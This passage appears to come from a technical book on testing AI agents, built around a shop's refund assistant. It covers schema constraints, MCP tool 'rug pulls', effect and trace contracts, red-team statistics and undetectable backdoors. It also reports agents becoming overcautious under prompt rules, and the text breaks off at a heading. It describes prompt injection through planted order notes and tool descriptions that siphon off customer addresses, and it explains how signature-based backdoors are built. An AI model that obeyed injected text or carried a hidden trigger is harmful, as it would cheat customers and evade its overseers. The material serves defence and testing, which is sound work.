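Constraining a model's output to a schema fixes its structure but corrects only some wrong answers. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, ran five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, 78.6% to 100% of outputs fitted the schema, depending on the model, and with constraints all of them did. Two models that had written the prices on a receipt as text gave the correct numbers once they had to write numbers. But in a task that called for a web search and then an email, the smallest model requested only the search, with or without constraints, because the schema allowed a single call. Another model produced both calls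 under one of the two constraint tools, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same gap on a benchmark of function calls. For Qwen3-8B, constrained decoding raised the share of validly formatted calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. The Llama and Mistral models already wrote valid calls every time, and the schema did not improve their correctness. These are all small models, so their error rates are weak evidence about the strongest models. But the gap arises because a schema that permits both $49 and $180 doesn't specify which amount is owed, and that is true for any model.

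Constraints can also change the content. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a rigid format can take away the space a small model may need to work through a problem. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that the model writes each field's name before its value, so the name can influence the value. Renaming `amount` to `approved_amount` might therefore change the refunds an assistant proposes, even though the schema still accepts the same numbers. A team that edits a schema should rerun its tests of the model's behaviour as well as its format checks.

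The refund service still needs its own schema check. Providers support only part of the JSON Schema language, as *ExtractBench* reports, so constrained decoding may not enforce some of the shop's rules. An intruder who calls the service directly also bypasses constrained decoding.

### The tool and its description

Much of the tool interface can be tested conventionally, without a model. *Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard that covers tools, requires every tool definition to include an input schema and allows an output schema. Servers must validate all inputs, and their structured results must match the output schema if there is one.

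The standard also separates two kinds of error. A protocol error means the request itself was faulty, for instance because it named a tool that doesn't exist. A tool execution error means the tool received the request but couldn't carry it out, perhaps because a date was in the past. The application should pass execution errors to the model, which can often correct the request and try again. A contract test for the refund server would therefore call a made-up tool and expect a protocol error, then request a refund of minus $5 and expect an execution error that explains the problem. It would also make a valid request and check the result against the output schema.

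Versions are harder to check. Since the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), every request has included the protocol version it uses, so a server can detect a mismatch on any call. But the protocol version doesn't show whether a particular tool has changed. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive releases from 8,900 MCP servers. It could compare only their descriptions, package names and network addresses, because the public registry keeps no versions of tool definitions.

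A change to a tool's description alone can be dangerous, because the model acts on the description. Suppose the shop connects its assistant to an outside parcel-tracking tool, and an employee reads and approves its description. A month later, the tool's owner adds an instruction to include the customer's home address in every query. If the schema already has a free-text field, it doesn't need to change, and every schema check still passes. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, calls such a change after approval a "rug pull". It reported in March 2026 that MCP clients did not alert users when a definition changed.

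The protocol has a notification for changed tool lists, but the server sends it, so a dishonest server can leave it out. A better check is for the shop to compute a hash of the definition it approved. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one letter of the text changes. The application computes the hash again whenever it fetches the tool list, and withholds the tool from the model if the two hashes differ. MCP-Scan, one of the defences that *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) reviews, pins approved descriptions for this purpose.

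A hash of a tool's description can't detect a change in the tool's behaviour. *ProbeID* (2026) tries to detect such changes by sending a tool the same recorded requests at intervals and comparing the answers. In repeated checks from 22 days onwards, the same seven tools behaved differently than they had at first, although every server still reported its original version number. In a simulated rug pull, running this check before using a tool reduced corrupted calls from 93 of 1,476 to 20 of 1,159.

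A tool's behaviour is an imperfect way to identify it, because legitimate tools also give new answers. For this reason, *ProbeID* excluded a tool that reports current weather conditions from its count of changed tools. Having too few probes is also a problem. In one trial, the method refused three of seven changes and accepted four, but it had only one recorded request to check for three of those four.

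### What a call does

A tool can do the wrong thing even when its description is unchanged and it accepts the right arguments. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) argues that MCP schemas leave out how a tool can fail and how it relates to other tools. An effect contract fills part of this gap by stating what must be true before a call and what the call may change.

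The most detailed method for testing one comes from Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*. They write a contract for each tool from the text that its interface shows to the agent, and every clause cites the words it came from. For the refund tool, the main clauses might be these:

| Clause | Refund contract |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The order exists, and the logged-in customer owns it and has paid for it |
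| Effect | The order's refunded total rises by the amount requested |
| Frame clause (state that must stay the same) | No other order changes, and neither does the delivery address on this one |
| Success signal | The service reports success only if the ledger shows the payment |

The customer's identity must come from the login, not the model, for the same reason that the approval must come from the staff system.

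To test the contract, a program starts a fresh copy of the system, records its state, makes one call, records the state again and compares the two records. It does this for at least one call that meets all the preconditions and, for each precondition, one call that breaks it. For example, an attempt to refund a stranger's order should produce an error and leave the ledger unchanged, while a permitted refund should change only one total.

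Bellibatlu and colleagues give an example from a simulated phone company. According to its documentation, a tool that adds mobile data requires the phone line to be active. The checker found a suspended line in the test data and requested 40 gigabytes for it. The tool added the data, created a bill for $80 and reported success, because someone had disabled the code that checked the line's status. A schema test would have missed this error.

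A model can draft some of the clauses. *Contract2Tool* (2026) uses a model to propose preconditions, effects and a risk level for each tool from its documentation and usage records, then validates the proposals against a fixed vocabulary. A contract derived from documentation will still omit whatever the documentation omits. If nobody wrote down that refunds go only to the order's owner, the model might guess the rule, but it can't be relied on to do so.

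The same clauses can also be checked in the live system. In *ToolGate* (2026), the program calls a tool only if the precondition holds, and adds the result to its trusted record of the situation only if the postcondition holds. The postcondition is checked after the tool has acted, so if a refund goes to the wrong account, rejecting the result keeps the error out of the assistant's records but doesn't bring the money back. For actions that can't be reversed, the important conditions therefore have to be preconditions.

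*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which the agent must supply a proof with each request and the system checks it before admitting the call. This would give very strong assurance, but only about the rules written into the contract.

### The order of steps

A trace contract is a rule about a whole run of the application, which a program checks against the record of that run. For example, a shop might require its assistant to read the returns policy before paying a refund. Each step is acceptable on its own, and only their order can break the rule.

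*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, March 2026) describes how to organise such checks. The framework records a run as a series of steps, including which agent acted, what it did, what came back, which evidence it relied on and which contracts the step passed or failed. A step contract checks a single step, for example whether the agent had permission for the call, while a trace contract checks the run so far. One of the framework's templates requires a verification within a set number of steps before any call that changes something outside the system. Another requires measurable progress, to catch agents that pass a task back and forth without finishing it.

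The checker reports the first step that broke a contract, which is useful because the visible damage may come much later. Paduraru and colleagues also test the application by trying to make it break its contracts. Their framework disturbs a run, for example by rewording a request, delaying a reply from a service or planting a note, and searches for the smallest disturbance that breaks a contract. It stores the failing run with the tool outputs and random seed so that developers can replay it after a change.

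During live operation, a policy component can allow a proposed action, block it, or rewrite it, for example by turning a large payment into a request for approval. The framework counts broken contracts separately from failed tasks, since an assistant that refuses every refund breaks no contract but fails at its task. Paduraru and colleagues explain how to set up such a system, but they give no experimental results to show how well it works.

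ContrAgent, which Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, introduced in September 2026, does come with experiments. It expresses rules in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Let B stand for a refund above $50 and A for an approval. The rule "no refund above $50 before approval" is then:

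(not B *until* A) *or* *always* not B

The second half covers runs in which nobody ever approves anything. ContrAgent turns each rule into a finite automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as events arrive. This rule needs three:

- *Waiting* is where every run begins. Messages, look-ups and small refunds leave the machine here. An approval moves it to *Approved*, and a refund above $50 moves it to *Violated*.
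- *Approved* allows refunds of any size, and no later event changes the state.
- *Violated* has no way out.

The same machine can work offline or online. Offline, it reads the record of a finished run and reports whether the run ended in *Violated*. Online, it examines each proposed call before the tool runs. If the call would lead to *Violated*, ContrAgent blocks it, stays in *Waiting* and tells the assistant what to do first. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same run always gets the same verdict.

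Drawing the automaton also reveals problems with the rule. Once a member of staff has approved $180 on order 1001, the machine stays in *Approved*, and the assistant could then refund $400 on order 1002. The shop needs a separate machine for each order, and each approval has to be for a specific amount. B also has to mean "a refund that takes the order's total above $50", so that the assistant can't split a large refund into small ones. ContrAgent can keep running totals in counters beside the automaton, but these would restart from zero if the customer opened a new chat, so the total has to come from the shop's refund ledger.

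The shop doesn't need a trace contract for this rule, because the refund service can look up the approval, as it did after the penetration test. Trace contracts are most useful when no database holds the relevant history. For example, Xiao and colleagues describe a rule that an agent which has read untrusted text must get confirmation before it sends anything. They constructed four runs that broke rules even though each call was legitimate on its own. A guard that checks one call at a time can't catch any of these runs, but ContrAgent caught all four.

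Some rules can't be broken until the session ends. If an agent must send a confirmation after each refund, for example, it could still do so at a later step. ContrAgent keeps the requirement open, reminds the agent of it, and records a failure only if the session ends without the confirmation.

### ContrAgent on four benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent once as a live gate and three times on recorded runs. ContrAgent grew out of open-source software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three authors work. In the table, "success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that it was stopped from completing.

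| Benchmark | Use of ContrAgent | Comparison | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench | Live gate in seven customer-service settings | No rules: 91% success, 32% safety. Rules in the prompt: 64%, 94%. A second model as guard: 24%, 98% | 90% success, 98% safety |
| AgentDojo (GPT-4o) | Replay of prompt-injection attacks | Attack success rate with no defence: 47.7%. Classifier: 7.95%. Tool filter: 6.84%. LlamaFirewall: 1.75% | 11.1% |
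| R-Judge | Finding the unsafe runs among 571 records | F1 score of GPT-4o: 74.4%. Human baseline: about 89% | 91.8% |
| τ²-bench | Checking 4,464 recorded runs against written policies | Claude 3.7 completed 25–60% of tasks reliably over four attempts | It completed none reliably without breaking a rule |

(The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of unsafe runs that were found.)

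The SOPBench result is the best argument for checking rules in code. Agents that had the rules in their prompt became too cautious and completed only 18% of the permitted tasks that involved ten or more rules. With a weaker model, safety fell from 94% to 45% when the rules were in the prompt, but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. The gate added a median of 0.135 seconds per task, compared with 1.34 seconds for the second model.

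But Xiao and colleagues built the contracts from the same operating procedures that define which SOPBench tasks are forbidden. The 98% therefore shows that an automaton reliably enforces a correctly written rule, not that a company would write the right rules. On 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from many models, the contracts caught about 75%, and Xiao and colleagues attribute nearly all the misses to rules the contracts lacked.

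The AgentDojo results warrant similar caution. ContrAgent blocks a call with side effects if its target, such as an email address, came from a tool's output and isn't on a list of legitimate targets. The list came partly from the benchmark's own reference solutions, which a real shop would not have. A version that learned from the recorded attacks cut their success rate to 0.79%, but it was tested on those same attacks. The other defences in the table stopped more attacks than the standard version of ContrAgent did, but sometimes the agent also completed far fewer ordinary tasks. With the classifier, it completed 41.9% of them, compared with 71.8% under ContrAgent and 72.6% with no defence.

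Of the attacks that got past ContrAgent, 82% involved no malicious tool call. They diverted the agent from its task or corrupted its written answer, so a gate on tool calls had nothing to block. The cases it missed on R-Judge also depended on the meaning of what was said. Another system, AgentAuditor, did better on R-Judge by using a language model as judge.

The zero on τ²-bench comes mostly from one rule. The policies forbid the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn, and Claude 3.7 did this in 97–99% of the runs it otherwise passed. Without that rule, its rate of reliable and compliant completions rises to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three settings. Other violations were more serious. For example, in 46% of its passing runs in the phone-company setting, o4-mini took an action before looking up the customer's data usage. Testers who count broken contracts therefore also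 need to explain which ones matter.

The models in these tests are old, so the rates for unprotected agents are out of date, but the automaton's speed and the consistency of its verdicts don't depend on the model.

### One refund, four checks

Suppose a customer who owns order 1001 is chatting with the assistant, and the assistant proposes a $49 refund on order 1002, which belongs to someone else. The proposal passes the schema check because 1002 is a valid order number and 49 is a positive number. It passes the tool interface check because `issue_refund` still has the definition that the shop approved. It also satisfies the trace contract because the refund is below $50. Only the effect contract blocks it, because its precondition requires the logged-in customer to own the order.

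Now change one fact. Order 1002 does belong to this customer, who received the parcel on time, is happy with it and has asked for the money anyway. The assistant pays, and every check passes. The table compares these refunds with two others:

| Proposed refund | Schema | Tool interface | Effect contract | Trace contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Forty-nine dollars", own order | Fails | – | – | – |
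| $49, a stranger's order | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| $180, own order, no approval | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| $49, own order, no refund due | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last refund is valid in form but is the wrong decision. The shop could catch this case by adding a precondition that every refund must match a recorded complaint, but the customer could then file a false complaint. If the shop also required a photograph, someone or something would have to judge whether it showed real damage.

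Each clause added to the contract turns part of the refund decision into a rule that code can check, so that part no longer depends on the model. The remaining question is whether the customer deserves the money, and a contract can settle it only if the shop can state the answer using facts in its systems. Otherwise, the shop has to judge the assistant's decisions as it would an employee's, by having staff review a sample of refunds and count the mistakes.

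### Testing a contract and enforcing it

A team can use the same contract to test the assistant before release and to block forbidden actions in live operation. Before release, the team can run the assistant many times and count how often it proposes something the contract forbids. This gives an estimate of the violation rate, with the uncertainty of any sample. In live operation, the team can enforce the contract by checking every call and refusing those that break it, so a forbidden refund doesn't go through however often the assistant proposes one.

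An enforced contract still needs testing, and traditional tests work for this. For example, a tester sends the refund service a request for another customer's order and checks that the service refuses it. This test should run in every build because a developer may disable a check, as happened in the phone-company tool.

The rate at which the assistant proposes forbidden calls is still worth measuring, partly because blocking them can reduce task success. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, success fell from 90% to 83% under ContrAgent because the agent didn't try again after receiving a message explaining the block, even though it was allowed to.

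Weng and colleagues rank constraints by who can break them. The weakest exist only in the prompt, as the shop's $50 rule once did. A constraint checked by code fails only when the check has a bug. The strongest come from leaving out a capability, since an assistant without a refund tool can't issue refunds.

Weng and colleagues studied 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model. One AI agent wrote the contract each place should have, based on a description of its purpose. It did not see the code, because someone who reads the code first tends to repeat its omissions. Another agent extracted the contract that the code enforced, and human reviewers checked the results. The program made checks both before and after the call at 82% of the places, but only 5.3% met the whole expected contract. For instance, one coding agent checked whether a reply contained code but not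 whether anyone had approved running it.

The 5.3% depends on how demanding the expected contracts were, and stricter ones could lower it further. The attacks are firmer evidence. Weng and colleagues tried to trigger 60 of the weaknesses left by these gaps and succeeded with 38. In all 38 cases, a small piece of code enforcing the missing constraint stopped the attack. However, they wrote each fix for an attack they already knew, so the result doesn't show how many unknown attacks a contract written in advance would stop.

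## What a passed or failed test can prove in theory

When the tester planted a note in the shop's order, the assistant paid out the full $180 in nine of 50 runs. One payment would have proved that the weakness existed, but no number of failed attempts could have ruled it out, because a different note might have worked. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972) that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show ...".

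Dijkstra's remark that testing can't show the absence of bugs is slightly too strong, and the exceptions matter for contract tests. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, points out that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if the number of inputs is finite. Even when it is infinite, a passed test proves the function correct for the inputs tried.

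Suppose the refund service's rule depends only on the order's new refund total, in whole cents up to $180, and on whether an approval is on record. A computer can try all 36,000 combinations in seconds. If they all pass, the shop has a proof that the rule works as written. But timing isn't one of the rule's inputs, so the proof doesn't cover two requests that arrive at the same moment, which is how the tester got $90 out of the service.

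Nobody can test the model on every possible delivery note. If a note has 500 characters, and each can be any of 100 symbols, there are 10^1,000 possible notes. The limit in the refund service guarantees, without such a search, that no note can produce an unapproved refund above $50, provided that the check is correct and every payment goes through it. A penetration tester can try to make either condition fail.

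A failed contract test proves only that the component doesn't match the contract. If the shop raises its limit to $75 and forgets to update the test, the refund service will fail the test even though it does what the shop wants.

### What clean runs are worth

Failed attacks can't prove that a weakness is absent, but they do limit how often an attack is likely to work. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

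p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give a formula for the upper bound on a side effect's rate when no patient in a small drug trial suffers it, and they warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. The same formula applies to the failure rate of an AI system that passes every test run. At 95% confidence, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs. After 50 clean runs the exact bound is 5.8%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs.

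A bound of 1% per attempt can still leave a large risk, because an attacker can try more than once. Even at a true success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A tester who made 300 attempts against the same system would have a 74% chance of seeing no successes. This is a good reason to limit attempts as well as to test. If the shop could limit the attacker to ten attempts, the chance of a success would fall to about 1%.

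When some attacks succeed, the tester needs a range and not just an average. Six successes in 200 attempts give a rate of 3%. The textbook formula gives a 95% interval of 0.6% to 5.4%, while the Wilson interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. The textbook formula calculates the effect of chance as if the observed rate were the true one. Wilson's method calculates it for each possible true rate and keeps the rates under which six successes in 200 would not be surprising.

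The textbook formula works badly for rare events. After no successes in 300 attempts, it gives a confidence interval from zero to zero, as if the tester had proved the attack impossible. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, also found that when the true rate is 0.5%, the supposed 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop occurs because one success in 592 trials gives an interval that ends just below 0.5%, and one success is a fairly common result. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or a similar one named after Jeffreys. For larger samples, they found little difference between these and a simpler alternative.

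Intervals also show when a repair has no measurable effect. After the shop began marking order notes as customers' text, the assistant's bad requests fell from nine in 50 to seven in 50. The Wilson intervals are roughly 10% to 31% before the change and 7% to 26% after it, which overlap so much that the shop has no good evidence that the marking helped.

### Which attacks the figure covers

These figures apply only to the attacks the tester sampled. If the tester ran one note 300 times, the 1% bound applies to that note. If the tester wrote 300 different notes and ran each once, it applies to the average note this tester would write. In both cases, the bound doesn't cover an attacker who thinks of different attacks.

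The same average success rate can also describe very different situations. A rate of 0.1% might mean that every note works once in a thousand attempts, or that one note in a thousand works every time. In the second situation, an attacker who repeats a randomly chosen note 1,000 times has only a 0.1% chance of success. But an attacker who keeps changing the wording will eventually find the note that works, and can then use it on every order with a 100% success rate.

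Real attackers also learn from their failures. If the assistant replies that it needs a manager's name, the attacker can include one in the next note. The attempts are then not independent draws from a fixed set, so the attacker's chances may exceed the 63% calculated above.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that aren't comparable. Suppose an attack works 3% of the time. A company that counts single attempts will report a 3% success rate, while one that allows ten independent attempts and counts the attack as successful if any of them works will report 26% for the same attack on the same system.

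More trials would narrow the interval around either number but wouldn't make the two comparable. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines this distinction for rare failures and tries to work out where more data would close the gap in the evidence.

A gap is especially hard to close when the failure depends on circumstances that testers rarely create. Suppose the assistant obeys planted notes only in Portuguese. One test message in 10,000 is in Portuguese, but after the shop opens in Brazil, one customer in 20 writes in it. In 300 tests, the expected number of Portuguese messages is 0.03. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that when this expected number is small, testers who see only inputs and outputs can't reduce their error below a certain floor. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't overcome this limit, but examining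 the model's internals can. A tester who thinks of Portuguese can write more tests in it, so the limit matters mainly for circumstances that nobody has thought of.

An owner who has a defence against each attack in a test report may still have no single defence that works against all of them. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) studies this difference mathematically, in a setting where the defender publishes a model and the attacker chooses inputs after seeing it. For classification, the paper shows that every learnable task has either a single attack that beats all defenders or a single defence that beats all attackers, as long as the winning side has roughly the square of the other side's computing resources.

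Open-ended tasks, such as generating text, are different because many answers may be valid. Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task for which, when the gap in resources is a little smaller, neither the universal attack nor the universal defence exists. Every attack fails against some defender, but no published model withstands them all. A defender who does further computation after receiving the input can still succeed. The result shows that a model can pass every attack on a list, with a new repair for each, and still not be secure. It doesn't show that today's language models behave like this, because the task is artificial and the proof needs several cryptographic assumptions.

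### Estimating what two testers missed

A company that hires two testers can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many flaws both missed. This method, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, comes from ecology, where biologists estimate a fish population by marking and releasing some fish, then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one tester finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and four flaws are on both lists. The second tester found four of the first tester's 12, or one third. If that tester finds about a third of all flaws, then the ten found must be about a third of the total, which is therefore 30:

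12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Between them the testers found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, so an estimated 12 remain.

The calculation assumes that the second tester was as likely to find the flaws the first had missed as the ones the first had found. In practice, some flaws are easier to find than others, and both testers tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose three of the four shared flaws are so obvious that any competent tester would find them. Without those three, the testers found nine and seven flaws with one in common, which gives an estimate of 63 harder flaws. Adding back the three obvious ones makes 66, of which 48 remain unfound. The same two lists are therefore consistent with either 12 or 48 unfound flaws.

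Testers who share notes or use the same scanner will also overlap too much. Testers who specialise can cause the opposite error. Someone who attacks servers and someone who writes prompts may have no findings in common, in which case the formula divides by zero. Experiments are needed to show how much real testers overlap.

Even without these biases, the estimate is rough when the numbers are small. With three flaws in common instead of four, the estimated number missing would be 21, and with five it would be seven. The estimate also depends on what testers of AI systems count as one flaw. Two notes that both fool the assistant might be separate findings or two examples of the same tendency in the model. The estimate is probably best used as a warning, because a small overlap is good evidence that many flaws remain to be found, but a large one is weak evidence that the testers have found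 nearly all of them.

### A backdoor that testing can't find

The flaws discussed so far were accidents, whereas a backdoor is a mechanism that someone deliberately hides in a model so that anyone who knows a secret can change its output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that assesses loan applications. The model is accurate on the bank's test data, but the company can make it approve any application by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to applicants.

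They prove that a dishonest trainer can plant such a backdoor under any training procedure, and that no efficient black-box test can distinguish the resulting model from the honest one. A black-box tester can submit any input but sees only the outputs. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

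The construction uses a digital signature, the method by which a computer checks that a message came from the holder of a secret key:

1. The trainer creates two keys. The secret key produces signatures, and the public key can only check them.
2. The trainer builds the honest model and adds a signature checker beside it. The checker treats one part of the input as a message and another part, such as those last digits, as a possible signature.
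3. If the signature is invalid, the model gives its honest answer. If it is valid, the checker replaces that answer with the one the trainer wants.
4. To use the backdoor, the trainer signs the message part of an application and writes the signature into the unimportant digits.

A tester can notice the backdoor only by submitting an input with a valid signature. Anyone who could do this without the secret key could forge signatures, so an efficient test for the backdoor would also be an efficient way to forge them. This is true even if the tester chooses each input based on earlier outputs. If a signature has 256 bits and only one value is valid for each message, a random guess works about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts. After 300 clean runs, the tester's 1% bound would be correct for random inputs, but the trainer could still trigger the backdoor every time. Seeing other people's altered applications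 wouldn't help the bank produce a new one.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved, although much of modern cryptography depends on them. It also assumes a malicious trainer, so it is not evidence that any company has planted such a backdoor or that accidental faults would be equally well hidden. The construction by Goldwasser and colleagues is not designed to hide the signature checker from someone who reads the model's weights and structure.

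A second backdoor construction, for certain simple networks with one hidden layer, is undetectable even to an efficient tester who has the full weights and the training data. An honest trainer fills the first layer with random numbers, while a dishonest one draws them from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. In one version, adding the secret to an input shifts a set of cosines by about half a cycle, which reverses their signs and therefore the model's decision. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems, which are the basis of much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers.

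In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out a weakness in this lattice construction. Someone without the secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more strongly, so the backdoor gives the trainer no special power. Their own backdoor, which works in deep networks, does give the trainer a special power to make two very different inputs produce almost the same output. The honest and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in telling them apart. However, the proof requires both a fixed random first layer that compresses the input and limits on how far later layers stretch or shrink distances. Ordinary language models aren't built this way.

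An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such a backdoor works only if the model learns from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

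Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the secret was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. The argument does not rule out attacks through the weights or the randomness of training, which the 2022 constructions use. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, and obtaining them may be the hardest part.

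### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a little further training may not work, because a dishonest trainer can build a network that such training leaves unchanged. They suggest running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the outputs. This can cancel a backdoor that relies on very small changes to the input. It fails if the trainer knows how much noise to expect and uses larger changes, and too much noise makes the model inaccurate.

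*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs whether or not anyone can see them. Its example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and for y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out u. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common result.

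The same method works against a backdoor because the owner never submits the suspicious input itself. If the model predicts a quantity that is close to a linear function of the input, the owner can query random points on a line through the suspicious input, use the answers to estimate the value there, and take the median of several such estimates. The attacker can corrupt the model's answer to one chosen input but can't corrupt its answers to most of the random points without making the model visibly inaccurate.

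The method depends on the structure of the correct answers. The 2024 proofs cover answers close to linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes small decision trees. No comparable structure is known for customer service, so the shop has no obvious way to replace a complaint about a damaged parcel with several random messages whose answers together determine whether a refund is due.

Another approach is to check each input as it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which the attacker must make a model misbehave on a randomly chosen trigger while leaving its answers to almost all other inputs unchanged. The defender receives a model and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The defender can learn from the model's answers to other inputs what its answer to this one should be,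 and flag the input if the actual answer differs.

This defence works efficiently for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues show that, under stronger cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits. Large neural networks can represent complicated circuits, so the owner can't rely on this defence without knowing more about what the network has learned.

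The shop's refund limit works against a backdoor just as it does against a planted note, even if the shop never learns that the backdoor exists. But a backdoor could make the assistant deny valid complaints without breaking the limit, and customers who were owed refunds would not get them.

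## Experiments on how much attack testing finds

Researchers can get some idea of how many flaws a tester missed by having several people attack the same system, or by attacking it with several methods, and then comparing the results. They first ran such experiments on ordinary software.

### Four methods on a medical records system

OpenMRS is an open-source medical records system that clinics use around the world. It has almost four million lines of code. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, searched it for flaws in four ways:

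- In static analysis, tools scan the source code for suspicious patterns without running it.
- In dynamic scanning, tools send malformed inputs to the running application.
- In systematic penetration testing, people write test cases in advance, here 131 of them based on an OWASP standard, and then carry them out.
- In exploratory penetration testing, people decide what to try as they go, using their experience and whatever they have just learned.

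| Method | Flaws found | Rated more severe | Found by no other method | Flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis (two tools) | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |
| Exploratory penetration testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Systematic penetration testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Dynamic scanning (two tools) | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |

Static analysis found by far the most flaws, and exploratory testing found the most severe ones. Only 30 of the 1,033 distinct flaws turned up under more than one method, and the other three methods found just one of the flaws that static analysis found. A team that skipped exploratory testing would have missed most of the severe injection flaws, a family that includes SQL injection. Systematic testing found few flaws, but it was the only method to find at least one in each of the nine OWASP categories the study could cover.

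The result on severity depends partly on a judgement by Elder and colleagues about 233 findings that the static tools had rated as high severity. The findings were all functions that didn't sufficiently restrict incoming requests, and the researchers moved them to the less severe group because each posed little risk by itself. If they had accepted the tools' ratings, static analysis would have led on severe flaws too, by 375 to 165. Their decision seems reasonable, since one of the dynamic scanners had reported a similar weakness as a single low-severity flaw, but a different team might have decided otherwise.

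The 185 exploratory findings also came from 62 students, or about three flaws per student. A company that hires one or two testers should expect far fewer. The hourly rates, which come from 12 student teams for each method, are a fairer comparison, and exploratory testing also had the highest rate.

An earlier study, *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (Austin, Holmgreen and Williams, 2013), used the same four methods on three smaller health-record systems. It also found that the methods mostly caught different flaws and that none caught every type. But it ranked exploratory testing last. In one of the systems, OpenEMR, the dynamic scanner found 71 flaws an hour, while the exploratory testers found 0.4.

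Much of this disagreement may come from how the studies counted flaws. On OpenMRS, the dynamic scanners raised 787 correct alerts, which Elder and colleagues traced to only 23 flaws, because one flaw can set off dozens of alerts. They suspect that the earlier study counted each alert as a flaw. A buyer who compares two testing firms by the length of their reports can make the same mistake. The scanners also raised false alarms. One produced 2,862 alerts on OpenMRS, of which 2,597 were wrong, nearly all because of a single badly fitting rule.

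The result for Tolven, another of the three earlier systems, is more worrying for anyone who relies on a clean report. One person spent 15 hours on exploratory testing and found no flaws, while systematic testing found 36. Most of these were failures to log events properly, which an exploratory tester might not look for, but the other seven included four in how the system identified its users.

Each of these studies covers only one to three applications. Few are like the OpenMRS study because that kind of research takes so much work. Four graduate students put in a combined eleven months of full-time work and another twenty months of part-time work, in addition to what the class did.

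### Ten professionals on one network

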